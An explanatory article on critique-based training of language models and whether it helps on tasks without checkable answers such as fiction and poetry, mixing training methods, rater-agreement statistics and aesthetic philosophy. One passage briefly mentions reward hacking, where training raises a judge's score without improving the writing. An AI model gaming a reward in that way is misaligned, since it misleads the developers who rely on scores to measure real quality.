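# Critique-Based Training and Tasks Without Checkable Criteria

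## How language models are trained on critiques

Critique-based training is a family of methods for improving a language model, a program that generates text, using written comments on its output. The comments may come from people, another model or the same model. Developers have applied these methods to safety, summarisation, mathematics and programming and, more recently, to fiction and poetry. Researchers dispute the common view that the methods work where somebody can check whether an answer is right, as in mathematics and code, but fail or weaken where nobody can, as in creative writing. Much of the dispute is about who wrote the comments and who or what decided that the text had improved.

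A *critique* is a written comment that names a flaw or strength in an output and may suggest a change. The *critic* is the model or person that writes the critique, and the *actor* is the model that produces and revises the output; one model can be both. A *judge* is a model or person that scores an output or picks the better of two, and need not explain the choice. A *verifier* is a procedure that determines whether an output is correct, such as an answer key, a proof checker or a unit test (a short program that checks whether a piece of code produces the expected result).

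A *rubric* is a written list of criteria by which a judge scores an output. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a ten-item example for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Five items are labeled "hard rule", such as naming exactly five artifacts, and five are labeled "principle", which is looser, such as using engaging language. One of the hard rules is that the response conveys intrigue and mystery, which a program cannot check by counting.

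### Three ways to change a model

Critiques feed into three standard training methods, none of which requires a critique.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers take a prompt and a finished answer and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make each token (a word or part of a word) in that answer more probable. The model learns to imitate the answers in the data, so the quality of the training depends on the quality of those answers.

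*Reinforcement learning* does not require example answers for the model to imitate. The model generates several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a single number called a *reward*, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-reward answers more probable. The reward can come from a verifier (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), a judge, or a reward model, which is trained on many human choices to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. As Lambert explains, a reward model at best approximates what people want, and unrestrained optimisation leads to answers that score well because of errors in that approximation.

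*Preference training* uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Developers can train a reward model on the pairs and then apply reinforcement learning, or they can train the language model on the pairs directly. The best-known direct method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO divides the probability the model currently assigns to each answer by the probability a frozen earlier copy assigns to it. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make this ratio larger for the preferred answer than for the rejected one.

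### One poem through the loop

Suppose that a user asks for four lines about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work. (The example is invented.) The actor produces a draft:

> The sea was dark, the night was long,
> The keeper hummed a lonely song.
> His heart was sad to say goodbye
> Beneath the still and starry sky.

The critic receives the request and the draft, and writes: "Dark" appears twice, and line three announces the keeper's sadness outright. Replace the last two lines and give him one thing to do. The actor then receives all three texts, the request, the draft and the critique, and writes a revision:

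> The sea was dark, the night was long,
> The keeper hummed a lonely song
> And wound the clock he would not hear
> Strike six above the empty pier.

So far the actor itself hasn't changed, so it may well use the sad heart again if the user asks for another poem tomorrow. For a lasting effect, developers have to turn the episode into training data. They can fine-tune the actor on the request and the revision, leaving out the draft and the critique, so that it becomes more likely to write like the revision on its first attempt. They can also store the revision and the draft as a preference pair, or have a judge score the poems and use the scores as rewards. A single poem would shift the parameters very little, so developers repeat the procedure over thousands of prompts.

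A critique gives the model more information than a score such as 4 out of 10. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, as does a choice between two texts, and a score on a ten-point scale carries a little over three. Many weak poems would earn a 4 for different reasons, and the score does not distinguish between them. Reinforcement learning also usually rewards the whole answer, so the draft's sound opening couplet and weak closing one receive the same credit. The critique locates the problem in the last two lines and proposes a fix. A finished poem by a good poet would help more, but it is harder to obtain. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes critiques as a middle ground, richer than a score and easier to obtain than a demonstration.

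Some systems produce both a critique and a score. In the story-writing experiment of *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an expert model, Claude Opus 4.1, reasons at length about the merits of a 1,000-word story and then gives it a single score. Training on the score alone would leave that reasoning unused.

Training methods differ in how much of a critique's information they keep. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), arranges them along a "compression spectrum", from training with the full text of the critique in the model's input to training with only a label showing which of two answers was better. Keeping more information isn't always better, because a mistaken critique can mislead the model in detail. The survey warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow wrong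 ones as readily as right ones.

### Four uses of critiques

The simplest way to use critiques is to have a model revise its output, without any training. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model draft, criticise and rewrite its own output for up to four rounds, with all earlier drafts and comments kept in its input. They prompted for feedback that was "actionable", meaning it contained a concrete step likely to improve the output, and "specific", meaning it pointed to particular phrases. The lighthouse critique meets both conditions, whereas "Make it more moving" would meet neither. Gains from this kind of revision don't carry over to later tasks, because the model's parameters don't change.

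Another use of critiques is to train the actor on the revisions they lead to. This began with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which used the method to make an assistant built by Anthropic less harmful, and *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), which used it for summaries. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues had tried a first version in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022).

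The two procedures differ in where the critique comes from. Bai and colleagues gave a model prompts that invited harmful answers, then had the same model criticise and rewrite its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen. They repeated this four times per prompt and fine-tuned a model on the revisions. In a later stage, a model picked the less harmful of two answers, and these choices were used as preference data for reinforcement learning. Scheurer and colleagues paid people to write the critiques. For each summary of a Reddit post, an annotator described its most important shortcoming, a model wrote five revisions, and a model selected the one that best incorporated the comment. They then used the selected revisions for fine-tuning. More recent work follows the same outline with other training methods. For instance, the self-distillation method of Song and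 colleagues uses reinforcement learning to make a model's first attempts resemble the second attempts it makes after a critique.

Developers can also train the actor itself to write critiques. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained a model to critique a possibly wrong answer to a question instead of answering the question. They maximised log P(c | x, y), the log-probability of the critique c given the question x and the answer y. The idea is that practice in finding faults carries over to solving problems. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a related method, in which a model learns to predict a teacher's critiques so that it can later correct itself without a teacher.

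Finally, training can improve the critic itself. In an early example, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models at OpenAI on critiques written by people. One example passage is a story about a quiet king who turns out to be Steve, from the video game Minecraft. The summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention the video game.

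A critic can learn by imitating human critics or by being rewarded for critiques that lead to better revisions. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach and defines a critique's utility as the probability that a revision made with it beats the draft. The actor writes five revisions per critique, and a judge compares each revision with the draft twice, swapping their order to cancel any bias towards the text shown first. A win for the revision counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the average of the ten scores is the estimated utility. For example, seven wins, one tie and two losses give 0.75. Training then makes high-utility critiques more probable.

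Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, object that such a reward can favor the wrong critique. A capable actor might improve the lighthouse poem while ignoring the comment, and a weak actor might ruin it while following excellent advice. Their judge therefore reads the request, draft, critique and revision together. It rates whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, whether the targeted aspect improved and whether the result still fits the request. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. The critic writes several critiques of the same draft, and training compares each critique's reward with the group's average. Since a critique that helps a weak actor may be useless to a stronger one, they update the critic and the actor in turn.

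### Where a standard of quality enters

None of these procedures runs on critiques alone. At four points, somebody or something has to determine what counts as good.

Training on critiques requires choosing which critiques to learn from. The lighthouse critique claims that "dark" appears twice, which anyone can confirm, and that announcing the keeper's sadness is a fault, which is a matter of taste. A reader fond of old ballads might reject the second claim. Saunders and colleagues had human labellers mark whether a critique was valid and helpful. Wang and colleagues used critiques from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and accepted that some were mistaken.

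Developers again need a standard when they reward the critic. Yu and colleagues use a judge model's preferences for both dialogue and mathematics. *RefCritic* (2025), whose experiments are mainly on mathematics, rewards the critic for how much its critique improves the revision and for correctly judging whether the solution is right. The second reward has no obvious equivalent when the task is to write a poem.

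Developers also have to decide which revisions to keep. In mathematics, they can keep those that reach the known answer. Scheurer and colleagues selected summaries by using a model to estimate how likely each revision was to have incorporated the feedback. They assumed that a summary that incorporates good feedback is a good summary, so their method depends heavily on the feedback. Kim and colleagues keep a revision only if it beats the draft in a direct comparison of quality, so their method depends instead on whatever makes the comparison.

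Researchers may also measure results differently from task to task within a single study. Yu and colleagues checked the revised mathematical answers against answer keys and ran the revised code on test cases. For dialogue and summaries, they had GPT-4 compare revisions with drafts and rate them out of ten, and they had people compare a small sample. A higher mathematics score means that more answers are correct, but a higher GPT-4 score is evidence of better summaries only to the extent that GPT-4's ratings can be trusted.

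## What it means for a task to have checkable criteria

Researchers often divide tasks into those with checkable answers and those without. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated judges of fiction, contrasts mathematics and code, where objective verification is possible, with creative writing, where one prompt can inspire countless valid stories. This division shows whether developers can use a verifier, but it groups very different tasks together. Asking what would settle a disagreement about an output is more informative. The answers fall into roughly five grades.

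| Grade | What would end a disagreement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Running it | A proof checker accepts a proof |
| Reference answer | Comparing the output with a known answer | The solution to an arithmetic problem |
| Written criteria | Reading the output against rules that people accepted beforehand | A request for exactly five museum artifacts |
| Expert agreement | Asking several experienced people, who may be unable to state all their reasons | Whether the dialogue in a story sounds natural |
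| Personal taste | Nothing | Whether a reader prefers comedy to tragedy |

Procedures and reference answers are verifiers, but they check only what someone designed them to check. Unit tests show that a program gives the right results only on the inputs the programmer thought to test. A proof checker establishes that a conclusion follows from its premises, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

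Reference answers work well when correct answers resemble one another. A short program can treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, but nobody can list all the acceptable stories about a lighthouse keeper. Researchers have scored stories with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. Fein and colleagues consider these measures poorly suited to open-ended writing. A good story might score low because it shares almost no phrases with the reference, and a clumsy paraphrase of the reference might score high.

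Written criteria vary the most in how checkable they are. People using Lambert's museum rubric can settle a disagreement about the number of artifacts by counting them, but for intrigue the rubric gives them only the word itself, so that item depends on expert agreement or taste.

It is harder to separate expert agreement from personal taste. In an August 2026 essay that Fitzgerald (2026) recommends in *Why We Like Things*, the critic Celine Nguyen reports never having enjoyed a story by Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, more than those of Lydia Davis. Nobody can correct Nguyen about what Nguyen enjoys, but someone who claimed that Davis writes better stories would be asking other readers to agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Aesthetic Judgment*, Immanuel Kant held that a judgment of taste must both rest on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure and have a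 claim to universality that a mere liking lacks.

### Hard to check or no standard at all

Some tasks have a standard that is slow or expensive to apply. Two readers who disagree about whether an 800-page novel contradicts itself could settle the matter by indexing every date, name and place in it, but few would bother. Discussions of creative writing often confuse this problem with having no standard. Fein and colleagues, for instance, describe objective verification of stories as impossible, then add that human experts judge reliably but cost too much at the scale of AI-generated text. If the experts are reliable, there is a standard of some kind, and the difficulty is paying to apply it.

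Delay can also be an obstacle. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume observed that Homer, who had pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier, was still admired in Paris and London. Hume trusted this lasting admiration more than any early verdict, because fashion, envy and friendship with the author distort first reactions. Developers can't wait that long for a training reward, but a slow test is a different problem from having no test.

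When a standard exists but is expensive to apply, developers can apply it to a sample during training. For example, they might ask editors to read 100 of the 50,000 stories a model has scored, then use the editors' judgments to estimate how often the scores are wrong. When no standard exists, the same exercise would show only that the editors and the model disagree.

### Five hard cases

Software with a pronouncing dictionary can check whether a line fits iambic pentameter, the usual metre of English sonnets, which has ten syllables with the stress on every second one. But poets depart from the pattern on purpose. The revised lighthouse poem has a shorter line of eight syllables, and its last line opens with two stresses, "Strike six", where the pattern calls for one. A program could correctly flag the departure, but it could not establish whether the extra stress is a mistake or a good imitation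 of a clock.

Continuity errors in a novel are easy to confirm but hard to find. If a character has green eyes in chapter two and brown eyes in chapter nine, anyone who sees the two passages side by side will agree that they conflict, so the novel itself serves as the reference answer. But someone has to notice the conflict first, which may take a full reading with notes. They also have to rule out that the narrator is lying or that the author wants readers to be suspicious.

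A faithful summary doesn't contradict its source or leave out anything important. A reader can check for contradictions claim by claim, but which omissions are important depends on what the summary is for. The Minecraft critique in the work of Saunders and colleagues concerns a summary that doesn't mention the video game. Anyone can confirm that omission, but a reader who wanted only the plot might not mind it.

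Whether a joke is funny comes closest to pure taste, but how audiences react to it is a matter of fact, and a comedian who tells it on twenty nights learns a good deal about how the next audience will react. However much people laugh, their laughter cannot establish that someone who did not laugh is mistaken. Hume remarked that comedy does not pass easily from one age or nation to another, and he thought it pointless to dispute a person's preference for comedy over tragedy.

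Critics call an ending *earned* when earlier events have prepared for it. They can point to some of this preparation in the text, such as a pistol in the first chapter that goes off in the last. But preparation can also make an ending predictable, so the same pistol might count for one ending and against another. Experienced readers may agree on which endings work but be unable to say how much preparation is enough. The question belongs with expert agreement to the extent that they do agree, and is otherwise a matter of taste.

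### Several grades in one story

Very short stories mix these grades. LitBench contains stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to prompts and vote for the stories they like. One prompt is for a story of 50 words or fewer with a twist ending. In the more popular of two responses, a woman draws back velvet curtains, sings in an echoing hall and bows to applause, then opens the "microphone", pours out shampoo and washes her hair. In the less popular one, Satan defeats God for good and smears blood on the walls, which turn out to belong to a white room in an asylum.

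The first story has exactly 50 words and the second has 48, so both meet the limit. A copy-editor would mark errors in both. The singer's story switches between past and present tense in its opening sentences, and the other contains the garbled phrase "fights between before". Most readers would probably agree that each ending changes the meaning of what came before. Judging how well the surprise works takes more experience, and a person who dislikes twist endings may like neither story.

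Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs from the collection to see how the preferred stories differed from the others. The preferred stories often had an unexpected turn or surprising humor, while many of the others felt dry, confusing or crowded with characters. Some of the losing stories had grammatical errors or were incoherent, but these faults were not typical of them. The faults that are easiest to confirm therefore explained little of readers' preferences. They might matter more in a weaker set of stories, since every story in the collection had at least ten upvotes, which presumably excluded much of the worst writing.

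### Can a critique be right without a rule?

If nobody can state the rule that a passage breaks, it is unclear what would make a critique of the passage correct and not just a report of the critic's preferences. Philosophers have argued about this question for human critics for centuries.

Hume starts with the sceptic's argument that feelings can't be false because, unlike opinions, they don't refer to anything beyond themselves. A thousand people with different feelings about a poem would then all be right. Hume accepts that beauty is not a quality in objects, but thinks that nobody believes the sceptic's conclusion when two works differ greatly in quality. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, as John Milton's equal would seem as absurd as someone who claimed that a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Hume thinks that tastes seem equal only when the works are close in quality.

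To explain how one person's taste can be better than another's, Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The bystanders ridicule them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume argues that the men's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel, although it would have been harder to convince anyone. He compares the key to general rules of art, because a critic's verdict can be right before anyone has found the rule that supports it. Critics find these rules by observing what has pleased people in many countries and ages, and can use them to silence a bad critic.

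The comparison has a weakness, because the key proves only that the wine had touched leather and iron. Each man also judged that this made the wine worse, which the key does not prove. The lighthouse critique has the same structure. It claims that "dark" appears twice in the draft, and counting shows that the word appears only once. Even if the word had appeared twice, the count would not have shown that the repetition was a fault. Counting also can't show whether the advice to stop announcing the keeper's sadness is good.

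Hume relies on qualified people for judgments of this kind. A true judge has good sense, practice, wide experience of comparing works, freedom from prejudice, and delicacy, which is the ability to notice small ingredients. The joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste. Hume thinks who qualifies is a question of fact, which people can investigate and argue about. Even so, nobody can settle some differences in taste. For example, a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age.

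Scholars disagree about which standard Hume had in mind. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, finds hints in Hume's essay of a rule, a joint decision, an ideal spectator and a test of time. The choice affects training because a rule could go into a rubric, while a joint decision requires a panel of readers and a test of time requires a long wait.

The American philosopher Arnold Isenberg, in "Critical Communication" (1949), denied that critics argue from rules. When a critic praises a painting for the wavelike contour of its foreground figures, the remark seems to depend on an unstated argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Concept of the Aesthetic* sets out in three steps: works with a certain feature are better for having it; this work has the feature; so this work is better for having it. Isenberg rejected the first premise. Nobody would agree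 in advance that a wavelike contour improves every painting, and he thought the same was true of any purely descriptive feature. In his view, the critic offers "directions for perceiving", which guide viewers to particular details and ways of grouping them until they see what the critic saw. A critique therefore needs no rule to succeed, but it does need an audience that can see the quality in question.

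Other philosophers have tried to restore the rules in a weaker form. Stephen Davies limited them to types of work, so that a feature might improve Hollywood westerns without improving films in general. John Bender replaced them with tendencies, so that works with the feature tend to be better. Either proposal would suit a rubric's author, who could write one list for sonnets and another for thrillers. The encyclopedia entry objects to both proposals that critics would presumably learn such principles by observing that good works have certain features, so they must already be able to recognise good works without the principles. Rules learned this way can be no more reliable than the critics' verdicts they are based on.

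Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) is about words that fall between neutral description and an overall verdict. Anyone of normal intelligence can see that a novel has many characters and deals with life in a manufacturing town, but it takes taste to see that the characters never come to life or that an episode strikes a false note. By taste Sibley meant an ability to notice things, rather than a liking for them. He called words such as "moving", "delicate" and "tightly-knit" aesthetic terms because people need this ability to apply them.

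Aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features, but Sibley argued that, apart from a few marginal cases, no list of ordinary features guarantees an aesthetic quality. He contrasted this with intelligence. Skill at chess can count for a person's being intelligent but not against it, and anyone who hears of enough such abilities has to admit that the person is intelligent. Pale colors and slender lines, however, are typical of both delicate and insipid things. Regular meter and rhyme give one poem strength and power, and make another monotonous. A description can rule out an aesthetic term, since a painting of only a few pale bars on a pale background cannot be garish, but no description, however full, can establish that the painting is delicate.

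Sibley imagined a man without taste who studies examples and works out rules for delicacy. The man might often be right, but a slight change in an object could make his rules fail. Other people could also deceive him by calling a clumsy vase delicate and explaining why. An automated judge that has learned which features usually accompany good writing may be open to the same errors, although how often such judges go wrong is an empirical question.

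In a later paper, Sibley argued that some aesthetic qualities count in a work's favor in general. Calling a play good because it is comical makes sense by itself, but calling it good because it lasts twelve minutes needs an explanation. A comic scene can still spoil a particular play. This helps explain why rubrics for fiction are difficult to write. "The dialogue is vivid" describes a quality that generally matters, but a judge needs taste to apply it. Anyone can apply "every scene contains dialogue", but bad stories can satisfy it. Criteria that bad writing can satisfy are one cause of reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving the writing.

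Sibley's answer to the question about rules is more radical than Hume's. Hume expected experience to supply general principles that would vindicate a good critic. Sibley thinks a critic can be right that a passage is lifeless even if no such principle exists, because the lifelessness is there for others to notice. Critics support such a claim by helping people notice the quality. They point out details, name the quality, use metaphors, repeat themselves and gesture at the canvas. They also invite people to imagine, for example, how flat a picture would look if the painter had used a lighter yellow and moved it to the right.

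Critique-based training lets developers make the change a critique suggests and look at the result. A reader who doubts the advice about the keeper's sadness can compare the draft with the revision. A better revision is some evidence for the advice, even without a general rule about sadness in poems. The evidence is weaker if the actor also changed other things. Kim and colleagues identified a similar problem with rewarding critics for successful revisions.

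Page (2025), in *Aesthetic Communication*, argues that Isenberg and Sibley underestimate how much a critic's words can express. Page's main example is a passage by the art historian T. J. Clark about Poussin's *Landscape with a Man Killed by a Snake*. Clark attributes the painting's particular balance to a brightly lit woman on a path, whose figure lets the painting accommodate the darkness of a snake devouring a dead man. Page holds that language can capture this quality, and that readers show they understand Clark's description when they can paraphrase and extend it. They can usually do this only if they know the painting. This is a reason to give an actor the draft along with the critique, as most of the training procedures do.

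### How far readers agree

If good critics notice what is there, people with similar experience should often reach similar verdicts. In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile devised a way to measure this agreement, the *consensual assessment technique*. People who know a field independently rate a set of works for creativity, without a rubric or a definition of creativity, and judge the works against one another rather than against an absolute standard. Researchers then calculate how closely the ratings agree. Fein and colleagues cite Amabile for the finding that expert readers agree strongly when they rank creative prose and poetry. They take this to suggest that a model could learn to recognise literary quality even if nobody has written down the criteria.

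Researchers often report the reliability of a panel's average rating, which can be much higher than the agreement between individual judges. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean rating of k judges as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between two judges' ratings. If r is only 0.3, the mean rating of ten judges has a reliability of 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81. Another panel of ten similar judges would then produce much the same ranking, even though two individual judges would often disagree. A developer who trains a model on one expert's ratings is therefore using a far noisier signal than the panel's average.

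High reliability doesn't guarantee that the judges are right. Judges who trained at the same school may agree more because they share a prejudice. Hume's standard was the joint verdict of people without prejudice, and a reliability figure cannot show whether a panel meets that condition.

Readers' votes are rougher evidence but much more plentiful. LitBench has 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing, with the more upvoted story in each pair marked as preferred. Fein and colleagues excluded pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. They also kept only pairs in which the preferred story was the more recent, so that longer exposure could not explain its lead. The preferred story was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length favored neither side.

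A simple model that used features such as introspection, emotional resonance and shifts in tone picked the preferred story in 61.2% of unseen pairs from the final collection, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models trained on the stories themselves reached 78%. These results show that the forum's users share preferences, but not whether they were responding to literary merit or to what is popular on the forum. Excluding near ties also makes readers look more consistent than they are, because it removes the pairs that Hume would have expected them to disagree about.

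Agreement was weaker when Fein and colleagues moved beyond Reddit. For each of 40 prompts, they generated 64 stories with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and used a reward model trained on the Reddit votes to pick the best and worst. They showed each pair to 10 to 13 people from a group of 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain. The workers agreed with the reward model in 56.4% of their judgments. This figure doesn't measure how often they agreed with one another. It would be the same if they had split almost evenly on every pair, or if they had been unanimous on every pair but disagreed with the reward model on nearly half of them.

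## The argument that reliable critiques need a checkable standard

The common view that critique training works for mathematics but not for fiction rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Training on critiques helps only if following them tends to raise the true quality of the output.
2. Developers can make sure of this only with a signal that is independent of the critic.
3. Open-ended tasks have no such signal.

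If all three are true, critique training might sometimes succeed on open-ended tasks, but developers could not rely on it.

An early version of the argument was about reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In *the problem with reasoners*, McLaughin described OpenAI's o1 models as "locked into domains with easy verification" and noted that o1-preview did worse at personal writing than the cheaper GPT-4o. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because OpenAI may have put little effort into training o1 to write.

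### What an average revision gains

A critic can find many real flaws and still make a model's output worse on average, because it may also object to passages that were fine. The expected change in quality per revision is

expected change = p·s·r·g − (1 − p)·f·h

Here p is the share of drafts with a real flaw, s is the chance that the critic finds it, r is the chance that the revision fixes it, and g is the gain from a fix. For drafts without a flaw, f is the chance that the critic objects (the false-alarm rate), and h is the harm from a needless change.

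Suppose that half of the drafts have a real flaw, that fixing a flaw raises a draft's quality by one point, and that a needless change lowers it by half a point. The table compares two invented critics.

| | Careful critic | Weak critic | Weak critic, perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a real flaw (s) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Revision fixes it (r) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False alarm (f) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
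| Gain from fixes | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Loss from needless changes | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Expected change | +0.255 | −0.05 | +0.10 |

The weak critic finds 40% of real flaws, but following its advice lowers quality. A perfect filter, a judge that rejects every revision worse than its draft, would turn this loss into a gain of 0.10 but add only 0.025 to the careful critic's result. A developer with a weak critic may therefore gain more from a better check on revisions than from a better critic.

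The result also depends on how good the drafts are. Without a filter, the weak critic would have no net effect if 60% of drafts had a real flaw, and would help if more did. A critic that helps a poor writer can therefore become harmful as the writer improves, which may happen during training. The formula somewhat overstates the benefit of critiques because it leaves out failed repairs that make a flawed draft worse.

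On tasks with answer keys, researchers can measure these rates. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 models answer questions and then reconsider their answers without any new information. The models weren't trained on their revisions, but the arithmetic is the same. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, corrected 35% of its wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems and spoiled 19% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. The larger Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of its right ones. But its accuracy fell by about one percentage point, because 89% of its first answers were right, which left far more answers to spoil than to correct.

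Further rounds of revision would not solve this problem. If both rates stayed constant, accuracy would settle at the correction rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is about 65% for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. The larger model's accuracy was higher than that before any revision. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives an upper bound for repeated self-correction and reports a case where accuracy fell towards that bound after researchers just asked a model "Are you sure?"

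The rates differ widely between models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a Claude model detected 10% of errors, while the older GPT-3.5 detected 82%. Some apparent corrections are spurious. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) points out that a grading program may fail to read a model's first answer but succeed with the second, which looks like a correction even if the answer is the same.

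Zhang's results also show that even an imperfect filter can make revision helpful. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, revised all its answers to the yes-or-no questions, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3%. When a gate used signals such as the model's confidence to decide which answers to revise, accuracy rose to 86.0%. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory. The gate also depended on an answer key, because Zhang trained it on examples of helpful and harmful revisions.

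Filtering is a good reason to doubt the premise that following critiques must tend to raise quality. The weak critic's advice does harm on average, but an actor trained only on the revisions that pass a good filter would still learn from better texts than its own drafts. Preference training can also use the failed revisions, as the rejected examples in preference pairs. Critique fine-tuning, the method of Wang and colleagues, involves no revisions at all. The choice of training examples has to track quality, but the critiques only have to lead to some good revisions for developers to choose from.

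### How good the check has to be

Without a verifier, the filter will make mistakes. Suppose a judge is right with probability q, whether a revision improves the draft or makes it worse. The weak critic's expected change is then 0.10q − 0.15(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 0.6. A judge that is right 55% of the time would reduce the damage but not remove it.

Developers can also use a judge without any critiques, by having the actor write n drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. Assume that quality and scores are both normally distributed, with correlation ρ, and that σ is the standard deviation of quality among the drafts. The expected gain over a random draft is then

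gain = ρ·σ·E[max of n]

where E[max of n] is the average size of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give a short proof. Measured in standard deviations, the quality of a draft is ρ times its score plus a remainder that is unrelated to the score. Choosing the highest score makes the first part as large as possible, while the remainder averages out to zero.

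For 16 drafts, E[max of n] is about 1.77, so a judge with ρ = 0.9 gains 1.59σ and a judge with ρ = 0.3 gains 0.53σ. Under the same assumptions, a judge picks the better of two random drafts with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is about 86% for ρ = 0.9 and 60% for ρ = 0.3.

Extra drafts are a poor substitute for a better judge, because E[max of n] grows very slowly with n. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), it never exceeds √(2 ln n). The judge with ρ = 0.3 needs about 14 drafts to match what the judge with ρ = 0.9 gains from two, and would need roughly ten million to match the better judge's gain from 16.

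These figures depend heavily on the normal assumptions, under which any judge with a positive correlation does better with more drafts. Real judges can behave differently. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a simple judge to score very short computer programs by their surface features. Its choices improved as the number of candidates rose to about 512, and then got worse. With 2,048 candidates, the programs it chose gave the right output on 10% of test inputs, compared with 83% for programs chosen by running them. Language models that judged more realistic programs did better than the normal assumptions predict. Their scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with correctness, but with 32 candidates their choices were worth 74% as much as a perfect verifier's, because they were good at ranking the best candidates.

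*Whether or Where?* (2026) explains both patterns by showing that the result of selection depends only on the average true quality at each rank in the judge's ordering. The top ranks matter more as the number of drafts grows. A judge may rate ordinary stories sensibly and still give its highest scores to stories that are bad in an unusual way, which its average accuracy would not reveal.

### Whether a model can check its own work

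The case for an independent signal is that a critic that also judges the revisions will favor those that follow its mistaken critiques. If it wrongly penalizes poems for naming an emotion, it will recommend cutting the mention of a lighthouse keeper's sadness, then rate the revision higher because the mention is gone.

Against this, a model may be better at recognising good work than at producing it, in which case its own judgments could still teach it something. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the *generation-verification gap* and define it as

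gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

J(f) is the average true quality of the outputs of a model f. A model g, which may be f itself, gives each output a score û_g. The function w turns scores into weights, for example 1 for outputs that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest, so f[w(û_g)] stands for the outputs of f after g has filtered them. The gap is how much the filter raises average quality. If a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and 46% of the answers that pass its own filter are correct, its gap is six percentage points.

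Self-improvement requires more than a positive gap. The outputs also have to vary in quality, so that there are better ones to select, and the training has to reproduce the quality of the filtered outputs.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models in several families. On mathematics problems, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before scoring. The gap vanished in four situations:

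- The smallest models had almost no gap on mathematics, even though they solved some of the problems.
- On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for models of every size. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of the questions correctly, but filtering its own answers hardly helped.
- On sudoku puzzles with a 4 × 4 grid, only the largest models had a gap worth mentioning. For the largest Qwen-2 model it was substantial, at 17 points on top of an accuracy of 9%.
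- When models trained repeatedly on their own filtered answers to mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models rejected answers that were correct but rare.

They also paired different models as writer and judge. More capable judges widened the gap, and more capable writers, whose mistakes were harder to spot, narrowed it.

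Later work complicates the result on trivia. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a fact as true before they could state it, so a gap between the two opened early in training and usually closed later. The studies measured different things. Davidson and colleagues mostly asked models about answers supplied by someone else, whereas Song and colleagues had models sort their own guesses. Still, a model's gap on facts seems to depend on how often it has seen them.

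The most direct evidence on fiction comes from *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), in which small Qwen models wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair and chose the overall winner. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to ones written in a single attempt more than half the time, and did so more often when there were more stories to choose from. Since GPT-5.2's preferences were the measure of quality, this part of the study shows only that a small model's preferences partly agree with a stronger model's.

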